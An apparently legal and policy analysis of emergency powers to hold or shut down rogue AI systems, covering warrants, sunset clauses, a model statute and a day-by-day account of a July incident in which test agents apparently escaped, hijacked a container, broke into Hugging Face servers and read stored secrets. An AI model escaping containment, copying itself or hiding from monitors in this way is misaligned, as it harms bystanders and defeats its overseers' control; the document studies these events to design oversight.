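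The government would have a respectable defence against a vagueness challenge. Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law, and under the draft an emergency order states exactly what the company must do. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime carried a "serious potential risk of physical injury", mainly because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply words like "substantial risk" to real conduct, and an official deciding whether to hold a particular machine is judging real conduct.

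The objection about arbitrary enforcement is stronger. "Dangerous to health" worked as a standard for food partly because inspectors and judges had long experience of bad food. Nobody has comparable experience of high-stakes contexts for AI, and an official with a grudge could find one almost anywhere.

After the June order to Anthropic, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would resolve it and the likelihood that other models would face similar restrictions. A statute should settle as much of this as possible in its text. It could name hospitals, power and water supplies and payment systems instead of referring to a "high-stakes context". The list would eventually turn out to be incomplete, but a conduct test for short holds would still cover an attack on an unlisted service.

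### How much Congress may leave to officials

Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power, but it may let officials fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down only two statutes, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted 6–3 to uphold a law that lets a federal agency set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies.

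*Touby*, the 1991 case on emergency drug listings, is the nearest precedent. The defendants argued that Congress had given the Attorney General too much discretion. The Court found enough guidance in the words "imminent hazard to the public safety" and the factors the Attorney General had to consider, even though a listing could lead to prison sentences. An AI trigger with a defined harm and a time limit should easily meet the same standard.

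Congress can't predict how AI systems will misbehave, which is the best argument for giving officials wide discretion. The best argument against it is that officials could stop any AI system in the country, an enormous power. The Court said in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that broader powers need more guidance from Congress. The three dissents in 2025 and parts of the 2026 tariff ruling suggest that some justices would go further.

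Vague wording also gives officials less freedom than they might expect. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If an official read "loss of control" broadly during an attack and ordered a shutdown, a court might rule a year later that the shutdown was unlawful. Congress can safely let the Secretary update a cost threshold, but it should itself define the conduct that triggers the authority.

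### What judges approved in the FBI's server operations

Direct action raises a further problem when the machine belongs to a bystander. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a warrant must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. A court can issue a warrant even if the owner is innocent. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police with a warrant to search a student newspaper that nobody suspected of a crime.

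The FBI's 2021 warrant for deleting web shells from Microsoft Exchange email servers was narrow. Two federal prosecutors released the warrant papers with their *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (Lowery and McIntyre, 2021). The warrant identified each web shell by its exact file path and gave agents 14 days to copy the listed shells as evidence and send commands to delete them. Agents could not copy anything else or otherwise change how the servers worked. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. It could wait up to 30 days before notifying the owners.

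In December 2023, the FBI sought a warrant that described its targets more broadly. Chinese state-sponsored hackers were hiding behind a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, made up of old home and office routers. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, agents did not yet have a complete list of the routers, so they asked for authority over any Cisco or NetGear router in the United States that carried the botnet's malware. They would find these routers by sending one of the botnet's own commands, which an uninfected router would not answer. Owners could reverse the FBI's changes.

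Such operations are becoming routine. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states. The FBI's September strategy calls for more frequent disruption (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*). In November, federal authorities removed Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

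In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, Edgar (2024), a former civil liberties official, praises the results of the takedowns but thinks a search warrant is the wrong instrument. The judge hears only from the government and decides whether there is probable cause, without asking whether the operation might go wrong. The judge may not know who owns the devices or where they are. Edgar worries that prosecutors could use the same theory to delete any software they consider illegal. In *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, Schwarz adds that search warrants exist to gather evidence, not to remove malware.

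The FBI's defenders can point out that its operations have apparently had no negative consequences, as Edgar notes. They can also point to the limits of voluntary action. In 2011, he writes, the FBI fought the Coreflood botnet by having internet providers warn their customers. This cut the number of infected American machines from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, but many were still infected.

### Could a warrant describe a rogue AI system?

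The existing rule would cause problems even before the description became an issue. It lets one judge authorise remote searches nationwide only when investigators are looking into a specific computer-damage crime and the damaged machines are in at least five judicial districts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). A copied model on a single rented server would not meet these conditions. If agents knew where the server was, they could ask a local judge for an ordinary warrant. A separate part of the rule covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means.

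The government would still need a suspected crime. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, says no court has decided how the main computer-crime statute applies to frontier AI. The firm thinks cases such as *United States v. Morris* (1991) support liability for rogue AI too. In *Morris*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. But he released it deliberately, so the comparison is weaker for a laboratory whose agents escape from a test.

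As for the description itself, the FBI's methods would transfer unevenly.

| How the warrant could identify the target | Where the FBI has used something similar | Difficulty with a rogue AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A file at a listed location | Exchange web shells | A copy can move or rename itself |
| Any machine that answers a certain command | The 2023 router botnet | Investigators need a signal that only the rogue copies answer |
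| Network addresses and technical fingerprints | A public warning about an AI attack tool | Addresses change, and lawful copies of a model may have the same fingerprint |
| "Any rogue AI system" | None of these operations | Agents would decide for themselves what to seize |

The public warning concerns ARTEX, a tool for automated cyberattacks. The FBI published 102 network addresses and other technical signs of its use (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Investigators can evidently describe some AI attacks in concrete terms, but identifying the software does not show that it is rogue, because thousands of people might lawfully run the same open-weight model.

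A warrant would be safer if it described the machine and what it was doing. In July, a warrant could have named the Modal customer's container and the outside account that OpenAI's agents were using to attack Hugging Face, without defining "rogue AI". The order should also begin by cutting the network connection. The FBI could test its delete command on the same types of router it planned to clean, but it can't know how an unfamiliar AI system will respond to commands.

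A judge also could not sign one warrant in January to cover any AI system that went rogue in July. Agents must generally carry out a warrant within 14 days. The *Grubbs* decision allows a warrant to take effect when a future event occurs, but only if there is probable cause to believe that the event will occur. Government lawyers can prepare a template, but a judge still has to see facts about a particular target.

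Congress could create a warrant for this purpose. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required warrants for housing inspections but let judges issue them without evidence of a crime. An AI warrant could likewise depend on the facts in the trigger, so judges could issue one even if an attack had no human culprit. The Court also said that officials might not need a warrant in an emergency, citing the Chicago poultry case. Edgar proposes a separate law for malware removal, with independent technical advice for judges and an audit after each operation, both of which would be useful here.

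*Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) allowed firefighters to enter a burning building without a warrant but required investigators to get one before returning weeks later. Similarly, in the first minutes of an attack, officials could sensibly isolate a machine first, then get a warrant before searching it or deleting anything. Civil libertarians would reasonably fear that officials would treat every AI incident as an emergency. But a judge approved the 2023 router warrant by telephone, so the statute should let officials skip the judge only when even a call would take too long.

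### Paying for a mistaken stop

The 1908 Court assumed that a wronged owner could recover damages from the inspectors. It quoted a Massachusetts case about a horse that officials had killed because they thought it had a contagious disease. Under that case, the state could kill the horse without a hearing, but the owner was entitled to one before having to bear the loss.

Suing is harder today because federal law generally protects individual officials from negligence claims over their work, so the owner must sue the government instead. The government has kept its immunity for many discretionary decisions and for damage caused by quarantines. A company could therefore prove that its AI system was never rogue and still recover nothing.

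The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. *Hodel* left individual mine owners free to seek compensation, but a claim over a two-day hold would rarely succeed. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building ban around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil facilities that the army destroyed in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese.

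The case for paying anyway is that a hold protects the public, so the public should bear the cost of mistakes. An agency that pays for its errors also has a reason to avoid them. But fear of a $200 million bill might make officials hesitate during a real attack, and a company may have caused the suspicion through its own carelessness. A public fund could pay the direct costs of innocent hosts and wrongly stopped operators, and pay less or nothing to those whose negligence contributed to the suspicion. The money should not come from the officials themselves, and perhaps not entirely from their agency's budget.

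### When a shutdown becomes a speech case

*Hodel* permits the government to act first and hold a hearing later "where only property rights are concerned", quoting an earlier case. A company might argue that shutting down its model also restricts speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and millions of people use models to write and find information. Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

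The government's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had moved to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and the Supreme Court saw no free-speech issue because the closure had nothing to do with the books. A trigger based on breaking into other people's computers has the same advantage, because officials would be stopping the intrusion regardless of what the system was writing.

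The company's argument is much stronger if officials act because of what a model tells people. Schwarz imagines the FBI using its malware powers to delete a film that had offended a foreign government. The Commerce Department's June order was far less extreme, but it did concern answers users could get from a jailbroken model. Those answers might include political criticism as well as working attack code, which the government has good reason to restrict. A statute that allowed action against any "dangerous output" would cover both.

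When the government censors speech in advance, the Court demands more than it did in *Hodel*. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. A statute that creates a separate power over widely used models with dangerous faults should therefore name the capability, such as producing working attack code, and require the government to take its case to a judge within days.

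## Setting expiry dates and renewal

An emergency power over AI systems may need up to four time limits. The first ends a single order, such as a 48-hour hold. The second ends a declared emergency, if the law relies on one. The third is a date for replacing the definition of a rogue system. The fourth is a sunset, a date when the whole power ends unless the legislature renews it.

| What expires | Possible length | What the limit prevents | If it expires during an operation |
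|---|---|---|---|
| A single order | 48 hours, or longer if a judge agrees | A temporary hold becoming a ban because nobody ended it | Officials must let the machine reconnect, even if they still suspect it |
| A declared emergency | One year | Extraordinary powers becoming normal | Officials can issue no new orders under it, but existing orders may continue |
| The definition | One year for numbers, longer for conduct | Officials judging new systems by a description of old ones | Existing orders stand, but officials need a valid definition for new ones |
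| The whole power | Two to five years | Congress losing control of a power that it granted in a hurry | Existing orders run to their own end dates |

The limit on a single order has the most immediate effect, because a dangerous system could go back online if the 48 hours ended while a judge was still reading the government's application. The statute could keep the hold in force, perhaps for at most one more day, while the judge considers an application that officials filed on time.

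A law with a built-in trigger does not need a declared emergency or its time limit. If a drafter uses a declared emergency, the National Emergencies Act is a reasonable model, because actions already taken and pending proceedings survive the end of an emergency.

Officials can't use a trigger without a definition, so an old definition should stay in force for a limited time if its replacement is late. Courts should judge each order by the definition in force when the official signed it.

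The AI Kill Switch Act, a July draft from the U.S. Congress, requires yearly updates of its thresholds for companies and models, but it sets no date for reviewing the definitions of a covered incident or a loss-of-control scenario. The authority it grants has no expiry date. If the Secretary missed a yearly update, the old thresholds would apparently stay in force.

### How section 215 ended

The best-known history of sunset clauses comes from two American surveillance powers. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI get secret court orders for business records and other "tangible things" in terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005 but kept extending it. When Congress passed a four-year extension in May 2011, President Obama was in France, so he had a machine in Washington sign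 it minutes before the deadline.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Many of the members of Congress who had voted for the 2011 extension had not known this. The power was due to expire again in June 2015, so they could demand changes in return for renewing it. It lapsed for a day before Congress restored it in a form that ended the bulk collection.

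Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never restored the power. The FBI could still use it for investigations that had begun before the lapse. For new ones, it had to rely on an older law that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental companies. Nobody has publicly shown that the lapse allowed an attack to succeed, though the secrecy of these investigations makes that hard to judge.

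### Section 702 and the deadline of June 2026

Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was due to run out in April 2026.

*Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes a late-night standoff in which lawmakers who wanted a warrant rule for the FBI allowed Section 702 only ten more days. A later law moved the expiry date to 12 June. That month, members of both parties voted down attempts to pass another temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 then expired for the first time.

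CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Part of the reason for their opposition had little to do with surveillance law. A sunset clause gives Congress a chance to reconsider a power, but it also lets members use renewal as leverage in other disputes.

Collection under FISA Section 702 continued after the section's repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a Brennan Center calculation that this allows collection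 until 17 March 2027.

Some lawmakers worried that companies would stop handing over data while they challenged their orders in court. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) found that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. After an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the surveillance court had set a precedent by ruling that it could still make a company obey a directive issued before the expiry.

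In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore section 702, warning that delay would put lives at risk. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the yearly defence bill without a proper debate. On 18 November it was still unclear whether the bill would include section 702.

Other security powers have also lapsed or depended on short extensions. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later for only a few months. In 2018, Congress granted a federal power to disable dangerous drones for four years. That power needed repeated short extensions after 2022 and lapsed in the same weeks of 2025.

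### Real review or routine renewal

Between December 2005 and June 2026, Congress passed at least 16 laws extending section 215 or section 702. Only four made real changes to the powers, in 2006 and 2015 for section 215 and in 2018 and 2024 for section 702. The rest did little more than move the expiry date, and several were short provisions in spending or defence bills.

The larger changes followed new evidence of how officials were using the power. The 2015 law came after Snowden's disclosures, and the 2024 law came after the surveillance court published rulings about improper FBI searches. A deadline seems to work best when Congress already has a specific problem to fix.

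A renewal can widen a power as well as restrict it. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, credits the 2024 law with more than 50 reforms to protect civil liberties. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) objected that the same law let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. Both descriptions are fair, and a Congress that renewed an AI power just after a frightening incident might likewise add safeguards and broaden the threat class in the same bill.

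Scrutiny seems to have had some effect on how often the FBI searches the section 702 data for Americans' communications. The number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The renewal doesn't deserve all the credit, because the 2024 law partly codified procedures that the FBI had already adopted. But the approaching deadline was probably one reason the FBI adopted them.

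Much of the systematic research on sunsets concerns American state agencies. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990 and found that about a third of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981 had repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time, and legislators often doubted that they were worth it. Texas has had more success. Its agencies expire, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature renews them, and a commission with its own staff reviews each one first. Texas has abolished or merged about 90 agencies this way since 1977.

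These findings apply only loosely to emergency powers, because a legislator who lets a security power lapse may be blamed for the next attack. Voting to abolish a licensing board carries little such risk. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, then kept it in force through renewals and new versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2000.

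A power that officials rarely use is especially hard to review. Congress repeatedly renewed a "lone wolf" surveillance provision for foreign terrorists with no known link to a group, although the government had never used it. An AI power might also go years without use. Reviewers would then need other evidence, such as the results of exercises, the false-alarm rates of monitoring tools, and incidents in which officials considered a hold but decided against it.

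### How quickly a definition could go out of date

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the length of task AI can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures this length, called a time horizon, as the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks are mostly in software.

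If the trend continued, task length would double every 3.6 months, growing by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) after *t* months and about tenfold in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its original data, which covers 2019 to 2025.

| Time since the definition was written | Growth if the doubling time is 3.6 months | Growth if it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
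| One year | About 10 times | About 3 times |
| Two years | About 100 times | About 11 times |
| Five years | About 100,000 times | About 380 times |

Suppose a model can do a task today that would take a skilled person one working day. At the faster rate, models could do tasks that would take that person two weeks after one year, about five months after two years, and roughly 400 years after five years. The last figure is hard to interpret. It is extrapolated from a few years of data, and nobody has tested a model on a task anywhere near that long.

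Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring over one year, when a 10% error either way would put growth between 8 and 13 times, but over five years the same error would put it between about 36,000 and 376,000 times.

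The measurements are less reliable for long tasks. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor also may not be equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

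Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which would be about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

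This objection is strong for ordinary office work, but it may be weaker for the conduct a rogue-AI law is meant to stop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. Breaking into a server is similarly easy to check, because the attempt either works or fails. So a drafter should not assume that progress in hacking will be as slow as progress in messier jobs.

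Even at the slower rate, the tasks AI systems can complete would become more than three times longer between yearly updates of the Kill Switch Act's thresholds. Ordinary rulemaking can take a year, so a new threshold might be out of date when it took effect. Under a faster procedure, the agency could update numbers and technical indicators every six months, and Congress could overrule the changes by passing a law.

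The definition of the conduct should last much longer. Running commands on another company's server without permission will mean much the same in 2031 as it does now, however capable the system is. It would be reasonable to review the wording every two or three years, mainly to look for harmful conduct it doesn't cover, such as attacks through channels open to everybody.

### The danger of permanence and the danger of a gap

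The argument for a sunset on the whole power is that Congress can't foresee how officials will use it. The 2001 authorisation for war had no expiry date, so presidents could extend it to new groups without asking Congress to renew it. If an AI power is permanent, Congress needs a new law to narrow it, which a president who likes the power can veto. With a sunset, supporters of the power have to assemble a majority to renew it.

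The argument against a sunset is that a rogue system might appear after the power has lapsed. If serious incidents happened at random about once a year, the chance of at least one during a six-week lapse would be about 11%. The yearly rate is invented, but the cybersecurity law did lapse for six weeks in 2025.

A lapse would also do more harm to an AI power than it has done to section 702. The surveillance court approves collection for a year at a time, so an approval can remain in force after the statute expires. An AI hold lasts two days, and each new incident needs a new order. If the power expired on a Friday, officials could finish the holds already in place but could not stop a system that started attacking on Saturday.

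If the statute expired, officials might improvise. Six days before section 702 expired, two Republican Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance after the lapse. An executive order could not create a power to disconnect private servers, so the government might again turn to export controls or another law not designed for the purpose, as it did with Anthropic in June. Companies would also lose the statute's protections when the government lost its power.

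If a power covers a broad class of threats, making it permanent is still a larger long-term risk than an accidental lapse, since the opportunities for misuse accumulate every year. A narrow power over systems that attack other people's machines, with a two-day limit and quick access to a judge, is less worrying. An accidental lapse in that power could easily do more harm than keeping it in force for a few extra years.

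### Making an accidental lapse less likely

The simplest precaution is to have the power expire in spring, early in a new Congress, away from budget deadlines and elections. The cybersecurity and drone powers both lapsed when federal funding ran out at the end of September, and Congress restored them when it reopened the government. A spring date would not guarantee a calm debate, as the April deadline for section 702 showed.

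Staggered expiry dates also help. If the rules for hosts, the power to order longer shutdowns and the power to act directly on machines expired in different years, one failed vote would not remove all of them. Congress would also have time to examine each part properly. The disadvantage is that frequent deadlines could turn renewal into a formality.

Congress could also allow an automatic extension of 60 or 90 days, but only if the agency has published its review on time. The power would then not lapse just because Congress was too busy to vote on renewal, and the agency could not gain time by withholding its report. The statute should allow only one extension, because an unlimited series would amount to a permanent power.

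Letting either chamber cancel the extension by a vote would probably be the kind of legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Congress can instead adopt a procedure that guarantees a vote on renewal before the deadline. Each chamber can change its own rules, so the guarantee would be more political than legal.

Transition rules could copy part of the approach in section 702. Existing holds should run to their normal end, judges should keep their authority over them, and hosts that obeyed an order should keep their protection from lawsuits. If a court had certified automatic indicators for a year, Congress could also allow holds based on them until the certificate expired, including holds for some new incidents. However, this could delay the sunset by up to a year past the date in the law, so limiting the extension to 60 days would be a better compromise.

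The most useful remedy is probably to let the broad class of authority expire before the narrow one. Congress might authorize officials, for two years, to place short holds on any AI system acting on other people's equipment without permission. It could authorize both short holds and longer shutdowns for five years, but only for listed conduct, such as a system copying itself onto strangers' servers or attacking essential services. If Congress did not renew the broad authority after two years, officials would lose the power that is easiest to misuse but could still respond to the clearest emergencies.

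By then the narrow list would be the older and less flexible part of the law, and a new kind of attack might be missing from it just after the broad class had expired. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a review of the list six months before the two-year date, while officials could still use the broad power against anything the list had missed.

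## A model clause tested against the cases

The following clause is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. It assumes American law and gives the first decision to the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

> (1) The Director may order a temporary hold on reasonable grounds to believe that:
>
> (a) an AI system is running commands on another person's computer, or copying itself there, without that person's permission, or did so within the past 72 hours;
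>
> (b) the system is causing serious harm or spreading to more computers, or probably will before anyone stops it; and
>
> (c) nobody entitled to direct the system can and will stop it promptly.
>
> (2) The Director must first confirm with the person whose computer it is that they gave no permission, make a reasonable effort to find whoever is entitled to direct the system, and record the specific facts that support each ground.
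>
> (3) A hold disconnects only the computers and accounts from which the system is acting. The Director must order someone who controls them to disconnect them. If nobody can and will do so in time, the Director may disconnect them directly, with a warrant unless waiting for one would probably lead to serious harm.
>
> (4) A hold ends after 48 hours, or earlier if it becomes clear that the system has permission or that someone entitled to direct it will stop it. Anyone affected may ask a judge to lift the hold, and the judge must rule within six hours. The Director may not order a second hold on the same facts. If the government applies for a shutdown in time, the hold may continue for up to 24 more hours while the judge decides.
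>
> (5) A judge may order a shutdown of the system for up to 30 days if it is more likely than not that the grounds for the hold existed, that the system would resume if reconnected, and that it has:
>
> (a) copied itself to another person's computer without permission;
>
> (b) taken administrator control of another person's network; or
>
> (c) disrupted a hospital, a power or water supply, or a payment system.
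>
> The shutdown may cover other copies of the same model only if they would probably do the same. If it would cut off more than a million users, the evidence must be clear and convincing. A judge may not order a shutdown once investigators have identified a person who is unlawfully directing the system.
>
> (6) Officials may not destroy a copy of the system unless a judge finds clear and convincing evidence that it remains dangerous. They must save a copy for investigators if they can.
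>
> (7) "Another person" means anyone except the system's developer or lawful operator. Permission gained by deception does not count. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury, a disruption listed in (5)(c), or an owner's loss of control over a computer.
>
> (8) This section expires on 31 March 2031. After 31 March 2029, the Director may order a hold only for conduct listed in (5). Orders already in force run to their end dates.

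### The choices behind the wording

"Running commands" is narrower than "gaining access". It leaves out an agent that reads public web pages or logs in with somebody's exposed password, which excludes many minor test failures. The narrower wording can also delay the trigger. According to OpenAI, a booby-trapped dataset caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its own credentials at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, but the agents did not run a command there until 16:07. For those eleven and a half hours, Hugging Face could not have reported any conduct that the clause covers.

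The clause applies only to conduct that has already happened, but the harm can still be a forecast. If a laboratory's staff warn that a model will probably copy itself to outside servers tonight, the Director cannot order a hold. This limit is deliberate because the laboratory can still switch the model off, and a separate power over developers should deal with a laboratory that won't. The clause also has no threshold for training cost or company size, because a cheap or stolen model can do just as much damage.

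The owner of the computer knows whether it gave permission, so (1)(a) requires the Director to ask. Whoever runs the system knows whether they can stop it, but officials may never find that person, so (1)(c) requires only a reasonable effort. The phrase "can and will" is based on Australia's "unwilling or unable" test.

The Director decides alone at first because the decision may have to come within the hour. A judge decides on the shutdown, and on stronger evidence, because a mistaken shutdown does more harm than a mistaken hold. The ruling is due within six hours so that the company has an answer before the hold ends. The 30-day limit matches the one on the coal-mine stop orders that the Supreme Court upheld in 1981.

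The sentence about other copies matters most to ordinary users. Without it, "the system" could mean every running copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the ones that customers were using safely during the July incident.

Both expiry dates assume the clause passes early in 2027. They fall in the first spring of a new Congress, which is why the narrow power lasts about four years instead of five.

### Eight cases under three texts

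In the table, "caught" means that officials could lawfully use the text to stop the system.

| Case | Result to aim for | Model clause | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July incident | Catch | Caught | Unclear | Not caught |
| A copied model attacking from rented servers | Catch | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| A stolen model run by criminals | Catch for the first hold | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
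| An authorised penetration test | Leave alone | Not caught | Unclear | Not caught |
| A contained research test | Leave alone | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| An abandoned but harmless agent | Leave alone | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| A widely used model with a dangerous fault | Leave to a separate power | Not caught | Unclear | Unclear |
| A defender's AI in a third party's machines | Leave alone while the defender can recall it | Unclear | Unclear | Not caught |

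The model clause is unclear about the defender's AI because (1)(c) depends on whether the defender *will* stop it as well as whether it can. A defender that recalls its agent when CISA telephones is safe from a hold, but one that refuses because it has nearly caught the intruder could face one. Allowing a hold in that case departs from the result to aim for, but it is probably the better rule for the bystander whose machines are involved.

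It is unclear whether the July draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is before the U.S. Congress, covers the July incident, because the draft excludes testing and applies a revenue test to companies. The draft does not cover the copied and stolen models, because its orders go only to a large AI company, which may have no control over the copy. A possible exception is a copy running at a cloud company that also sells the same model, since that company might itself count as a covered entity.

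It is unclear whether the draft covers penetration tests, in which testers often try to evade their client's alarms to find out whether anyone notices. The draft treats an AI system's concealment of an action "from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism" as a covered incident, but doesn't specify whose mechanism. A court would probably limit the phrase to tools that monitor the AI system itself, and the exclusion for "structured testing" might protect the tester anyway. That exclusion would not protect the defender's agent, which may be hiding from the intruder but isn't testing anything.

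Whether the draft applies to the widely used model depends on whether the fault has already caused a covered incident. Applying it would not be a mistake in itself, because an order to the developer is the right remedy. But the draft offers the same remedy whether the fault has killed ten people or hidden one action from a monitor, and relies on the word "proportionate" to distinguish the two.

The British text, UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), does not cover the July incident because the main model was never available to the public and the break-in posed no catastrophic risk. It does not cover the copied and stolen models because nobody is offering those copies to the public or to essential services. Fixing that definition would still leave small hosts unregulated, and a copied model could rent a few machines from one of them. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience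 (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records the government's plan to regulate only medium and large third-party data centres and very large ones that companies run for themselves.

The amendment would cover a faulty public model if the fault knocked out hospital networks across the country, since that is an "operational compromise", but not if it led the model to give millions of people dangerous medical advice, because no network would be compromised.

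The model clause's good results are weak evidence in its favour, because it was drafted with these eight cases in mind. It misses two other cases because neither involved running commands on a stranger's computer. The agents that flooded the German wiki used a page that anyone could edit, and the UK institute's agent offered malicious code to a software project through the normal channel. Adding "or using a service against its owner's wishes" would cover the wiki case, but it would also cover spam bots.

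### The July incident, day by day

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The third column shows how the clause applies to what was really happening, and the last column shows what an official could have known at the time.

| Date | What the agents did | Grounds for a hold? | What an official could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Installed a relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service using strangers' login tokens | No, because there was no serious harm | Nothing |
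| 26 June to 8 July | Took over OpenAI's own package server and, after it was rebuilt, reached the internet again | No, because they had taken over no outsider's computer | Nothing |
| 9 July | Took over the Modal customer's container | Yes | Nothing, unless the customer noticed |
| 11 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Yes | Nothing until Hugging Face noticed |
| 12 July | Gained administrator-level access to several clusters | Yes, and for a shutdown too | Nothing until Hugging Face noticed |
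| 13 July | Carried out the last of the attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Hugging Face's logs, if it had called that day |
| 16 July | Nothing listed in OpenAI's timeline | Unclear | Hugging Face's public disclosure |
| 19 and 20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems until staff stopped the tests | No, because OpenAI was stopping them | OpenAI's role, from 20 July |

The entry for 26 May is a useful test of the harm requirement. Six weeks before they took over the container, the agents were already running their own program, a small relay, on somebody else's equipment. The relay did no visible damage, but a clause based on conduct alone would have allowed a hold.

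On the facts, a hold first became lawful on 9 July. By that evening, the agents had full control of the container. A lawyer could argue that the application's owner had given everyone access, because it accepted requests without a login. But permission to send requests to a program does not include permission to take over the machine it runs on.

An official could not have acted that day, because no victim had complained. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July at the earliest. If the company had called CISA that Monday, the Director would have had its logs of an automated attack and its confirmation that it had not given permission. The Director could then have asked the hosting companies whether anyone responsible for the attack was willing to stop it. If no such person was found, a hold on the Modal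 customer's container and the outside storage account would have been lawful on 13 July.

The hold would have come late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the attack down into about 17,600 actions, of which 1,130 took place on 13 July. A hold that day could have prevented at most 6% of the actions, while a hold on the evening of 10 July would have come before 72% of them. No wording of the clause can make up for a victim not knowing it is under attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

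The inquiry that has to come with the hold might have been more useful than the hold itself. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server, though it isn't public when the company noticed it. If officials had seen that name on 13 July and called OpenAI, the tests could have ended six days earlier, before the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets.

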